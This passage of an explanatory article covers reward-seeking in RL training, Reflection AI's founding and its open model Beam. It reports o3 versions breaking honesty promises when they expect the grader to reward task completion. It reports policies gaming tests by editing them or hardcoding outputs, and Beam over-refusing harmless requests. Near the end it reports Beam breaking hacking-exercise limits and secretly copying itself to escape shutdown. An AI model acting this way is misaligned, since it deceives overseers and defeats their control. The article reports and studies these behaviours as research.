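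They applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that didn't include safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run when the documents didn't mention the grader and instead set, for example, users against OpenAI's leadership.

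Another test gave the model a choice between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was the more honest of the two when it expected honesty to be rewarded, so it would have looked safer in a test where the grader clearly rewarded honesty.

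This is strong evidence about one training run, but it may not apply to others. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and didn't find the effect. Olmo probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, which might explain the difference. The o3 results also come from coding tasks, so they are weak evidence about a chatbot like Gemini 1.0 that learned mainly from human preferences.

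If reward-seeking does become common, new ratings will work less well against it than they do against the refusal problem. New ratings correct a particular error in the reward model, and a policy that has only learned the behavior this error rewarded then unlearns it. A reward-seeking policy could instead learn what the graders now check, and behave differently when it predicts they won't check.

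### Predicting which habits spread

Reward-seeking might also become more likely as training becomes more varied, because working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, while a trick that exploits one test suite is useless elsewhere. *Physics of RL* develops this argument in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

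Researchers have since begun to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to let developers find and change the pressure that produces a bad trait, instead of training against the trait afterwards.

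In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Soubki, Tan and Cranmer reached a related result using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation states that the change in a trait is proportional to its covariance with reproductive success, or how strongly the two go together. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success, so a trait can spread because high-scoring answers happen to have it, even if nobody meant to reward it. The equation's estimates closely tracked the changes the researchers observed in language models during training.

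The equation suggests why a collapse might look sudden in Laskin's example. If refusals score 1 point higher than other answers, their covariance with reward is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are refusals. That is about 0.01 when 1% of answers are refusals and 0.25 when half are, so refusals spread about 25 times as fast at 50% as at 1%. Developers who only watched the refusal rate might see nothing wrong for a long time. They could catch the problem earlier by sampling answers to harmless questions and checking whether refusals score higher, but they would need to repeat the check as the policy changed.

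## From Gemini post-training to the founding of Reflection AI

Antonoglou and Laskin founded Reflection AI in 2024 to build agents. Laskin defines an agent as an AI system that takes as many steps as it needs in some environment to reach a goal. By that definition AlphaGo was an agent, and so is a program that fixes bugs in a company's code. In a 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, Laskin said that working with Antonoglou on Gemini inspired the company.

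### The argument from chat to agents

Laskin argued that a pre-trained language model is already close to being a good chatbot, and that RLHF closes the gap. He concluded that this recipe was not specific to chat. It produced chatbots because the data came from chats, so data for another capability should produce that capability too.

He thought agents mainly lacked depth. Chatbots could do many things fairly well, while AlphaGo played Go better than any human but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Depth is hard because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finishes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. In his own interview with Sequoia Capital, Antonoglou proposed building agents that notice and correct their mistakes. If the agent in this example caught and corrected nine mistakes in ten, its success rate would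 rise to 90%.

Laskin's recipe for agents requires tasks, an environment to attempt them in, a starting model that sometimes succeeds, and a way to check success at scale. The model must sometimes succeed because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. In 2024 coding agents solved about 13% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, and Laskin thought that was enough to begin. If a model attempts each task eight times, with a 13% chance of success on each attempt, it succeeds at least once on 67% of tasks, so training usually has something to reinforce. The figure drops to fewer than 1% of tasks if the chance is 0.1%.

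He considered checking success the hardest part.

### Why they left Google

Laskin said that he and Antonoglou could have stayed and worked on agents at DeepMind, but they expected to move much faster on their own. In his view, large companies treated the depth and reliability of agents as "side quests". Antonoglou explained the term in his Sequoia Capital interview, saying that a big laboratory has one main project and many smaller ones meant to feed into it, but the smaller ones get fewer resources and less attention from leadership, so they "tend to atrophy". He added that a start-up has less bureaucracy and no old products to protect.

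Neither founder gave an example from Google, so it is hard to check whether this was a fair description of the company in 2024.

Antonoglou and Laskin give different reasons for the plan for Reflection. In his interview, also from 2024, Antonoglou drew on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero. He said that one version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games, while an agent built on a language model might do something amazing once in every two or ten attempts. He also expected laboratories to run out of good human text. Reinforcement learning could reduce the need for it because an agent generates its own experience. None of these arguments depends on Gemini, so the evidence that Gemini inspired the company comes mainly from Laskin.

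The insight also sounds less exclusive in Laskin's account than Reflection's investors suggest. He told Sequoia Capital that the Gemini team was doing what "everyone is working on". OpenAI had published the basic method in 2022, so any competent laboratory could have drawn the same conclusion. The founders more likely gained practical knowledge from Gemini, especially of how reward models fail.

### From Asimov to Beam

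Reflection's first product, the 2025 coding tool Asimov, initially ran on other companies' models, so it was a poor test of the founders' training recipe. The company then turned to open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and modify. It announced the first, Beam, on 5 October 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reported that the company released the weights on 16 October, along with code for customising the model.

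The reasons for this turn were new, since openness had played no part in the argument that Laskin drew from Gemini. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, quotes Laskin as saying "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it’s open". Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, present Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that can't or won't use Chinese models. The chipmaker Nvidia backs Reflection, and Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that Reflection has deals with several US government agencies and billion-dollar agreements for computing power.

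Beam does test that argument, because Reflection has described its training in far more detail than Google described Gemini's. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company post-trained two copies of the same model. One became an agent that could write software, solve scientific problems, search the web and do office work, and the other a conversational assistant trained to be safe, accurate and helpful. A third copy then learned from both by generating its own answers and adjusting its word-by-word probabilities to match those of whichever of the two suited the task.

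Both teachers went through a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which supports Laskin's claim that the recipe isn't specific to chat. But Reflection gave them different data and rewards, and trained them separately until the end. Laskin had allowed for some of these differences in 2024, when he said chat is subjective and needs different algorithms from tasks with an objective result.

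He was less accurate in expecting products to supply the tasks. Reflection instead took them from open-source collections, bought them from vendors and generated them artificially. It started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million after removing those that were faulty, too easy or too hard. The agent's training compared several attempts at the same task and strengthened those that scored above the group's average, so the agent had nothing to learn from a task if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. The model could reliably solve about 10% of the competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end.

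Training Beam on some kinds of tasks also improved its performance on others. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a long stretch of training with no web-search tasks. This improvement conflicts with Laskin's earlier argument that each capability needs its own data.

Laskin also said in 2024 that the missing ingredient was the kind of search AlphaGo used. Reflection trained Beam's agent with a simpler method, closer to AlphaGo's first round of self-play than to AlphaZero's cycle of search and imitation.

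The results partly support the founders' belief that they would move faster outside Google. Reflection took about two and a half years to release a model of its own, and several Chinese open models were already better agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives these scores, in per cent, for software engineering (DeepSWE), command-line work (Terminal-Bench) and business tasks that span several applications (AutomationBench).

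| | Beam | GLM 5.2 | GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 43.3 | 44.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 80.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| AutomationBench | 39.3 | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Parameters used per token | 23 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion | 104 billion | 16 billion |

Reflection says Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. Beam does use fewer parameters per token than most of these rivals, but DeepSeek's model uses fewer still and scores higher than Beam on all three tests. The total computing power also depends on how many tokens each model generates.

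### Checking that an agent has succeeded

Laskin pointed out in 2024 that code can pass its tests and still be wrong. An agent's work can therefore be hard to judge, even though a task seems to have a clearer measure of success than a conversation. For example, if a task asks for a function that identifies leap years and the tests try only 2023 and 2024, a function that accepts every year divisible by four will pass, though it is wrong about 1900. A function that just contains the two expected answers will also pass.

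Reflection faced this problem throughout Beam's training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that a model may change the tests, write in the expected outputs or exploit a weakness in the grading software. Reflection therefore graded software submissions in a separate environment that the agent couldn't alter. For command-line tasks, it also built an adversarial agent that tried to get full marks with wrong or incomplete solutions, and removed every task on which that agent succeeded. Another model judged the solutions that passed their tests, and any solution it found to be cheating earned no more than a failed attempt of the same length. Reflection had to keep updating the judge's instructions as the policy found new ways to cheat.

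The reward for these supposedly verifiable tasks therefore still depended partly on a model's judgement, and for reports, spreadsheets and presentations it depended almost entirely on that judgement. The judge model scored each document against a weighted list of criteria, and Reflection converted the total into a pass or a fail. Even on science questions, a correct solution could fail because it took gravity as 9.8 metres per second squared when the reference answer used 9.81, so Reflection rewrote such questions to specify the constants.

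Laskin was right that checking success would be the hardest part. But his contrast between subjective chat and objective tasks holds only for a fairly narrow set of problems, and both require skill in building judges that a policy can't exploit. That is the strongest reason to think his Gemini experience was useful to the company.

### Gemini's problems return

The assistant's training resembled Gemini 1.0's more closely than the agent's did. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection collected human ratings of its latest models' answers every two weeks and used them to recalibrate a reward model. In the first version of this recipe, the model's scores in held-out comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model, a failure Laskin had described two years earlier. The second version used stronger judges and better answers to compare against,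 but its scores levelled off early. Reflection closed more of the loopholes for the third version, and its scores kept improving. Reflection's automatic judge predicted that people would prefer Beam to GLM 5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and they preferred it in 56.3%.

The assistant still carried habits from one kind of task into another. Some of its training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection added two automatic graders to penalise this and related habits. Laskin's example of a chatbot that learns to refuse too much also remains relevant, since Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on Reflection's own safety tests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones.

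Reflection also developed a way to predict which habits would spread. Its equation is:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that show the habit, and L is the logarithm of its odds, π/(1 − π). The advantage g measures how much better those answers score than the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the speed of learning. The equation implies that π grows at a rate proportional to gπ²(1 − π)². With the same advantage, a habit found in half of all answers would spread about 640 times as fast as one found in 1%, compared with about 25 times under the Price equation.

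A related equation for total reward, with its constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. Reflection used the method to find and suppress habits such as needless formatting. This goes well beyond Laskin's 2024 warning about reward models. But the technical report lists Antonoglou and Laskin alphabetically among the contributors, without roles, so it doesn't show how much either of them contributed.

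### Is a reliable agent a safe one?

Laskin told Sequoia Capital that "safety is reliability". He said that an agent that breaks things on a computer is unsafe, and that people want these systems to work as intended.

An agent can reliably pursue the wrong goal. A chatbot that refuses every question, for example, is perfectly consistent. Laskin's wording partly addresses this objection, because an agent that follows a badly written instruction to a bad result hasn't done what its user intended. But "reliability" then includes the hardest part of the problem, which is checking whether an agent does what people intend when the available tests measure only what they managed to specify. His definition also fails when the user intends harm, since an agent that reliably helps someone build a weapon isn't safe.

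Reflection effectively conceded the last point in its later work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks safety above both following instructions and being helpful, and Reflection trained Beam to refuse dangerous requests no matter how clearly the user states them.

Tests of Beam also somewhat support the objection. The security company Gray Swan gave Beam hacking exercises that limited which systems it could attack. Beam stayed within the limit in all five attempts when it could solve the exercise that way, but broke it in four out of five when it could not finish otherwise.

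In one of Reflection's own simulations, Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an external workspace so the copy could complete the work, and told nobody, even though it had usually acknowledged in its reasoning that this wasn't allowed. Reflection tested three scenarios about continuing to run without permission and found violations in about 30% of valid runs, all in this scenario. If the three scenarios had similar numbers of valid runs, Beam did this in nearly every valid run of this one.

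Reflection rated Beam's risk of escaping human control as "Limited", partly because Beam was trying to finish its task, not to preserve itself. This is only mildly reassuring, because the objection is that an agent will override limits to complete its assignment. Several other models never attempted the copying because they didn't notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Making agents better at finishing tasks could therefore make such overrides more common. However, the simulation doesn't show that Beam could get past real security controls.

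### The forecasts so far

Antonoglou predicted in 2024 that agents would solve 50% of SWE-bench within one to three years and 90% within three to five. The first forecast was right, and probably too cautious. Beam scores 81.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people have checked for faulty problems, and it scored 49.2% before post-training. The second forecast covers 2027 to 2029, but the best models may already have reached 90%, since several are well ahead of Beam on other programming tests.

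He also thought agents would have to become reliable to reach these scores. That looks less accurate, because Beam solves over 80% of one set of software problems but only 43% of the harder DeepSWE set.

Laskin predicted that something resembling "digital AGI" was about three years away, which means 2027. By this he meant an agent with the breadth of a language model and depth closer to AlphaGo's. Progress since then has been fast enough to make the date plausible. Coding agents solved 13% of SWE-bench in 2024, and open models now complete around 90% of Terminal-Bench. But Laskin didn't say how to recognise digital AGI, so people could easily disagree in 2027 about whether it had arrived.

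Antonoglou predicted that language models would have their "AlphaZero moment" within five years, when more computing power would turn directly into more intelligence without human intervention. Beam fits the part about computing power. Its main training runs included more than 80 million attempts at tasks, and Reflection reports that Beam's abilities kept improving as computing power increased, with no sign of levelling off.

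The second half is further away. People chose Beam's tasks, repaired its tests and rated its conversations. They also had to keep finding harder problems, whereas AlphaZero's self-play games stayed difficult without anyone's help because its opponent improved whenever it did. Reflection had to introduce a harder set of programming tasks late in the run, and by the end of training most of its artificially generated web-search questions had become too easy to be useful.
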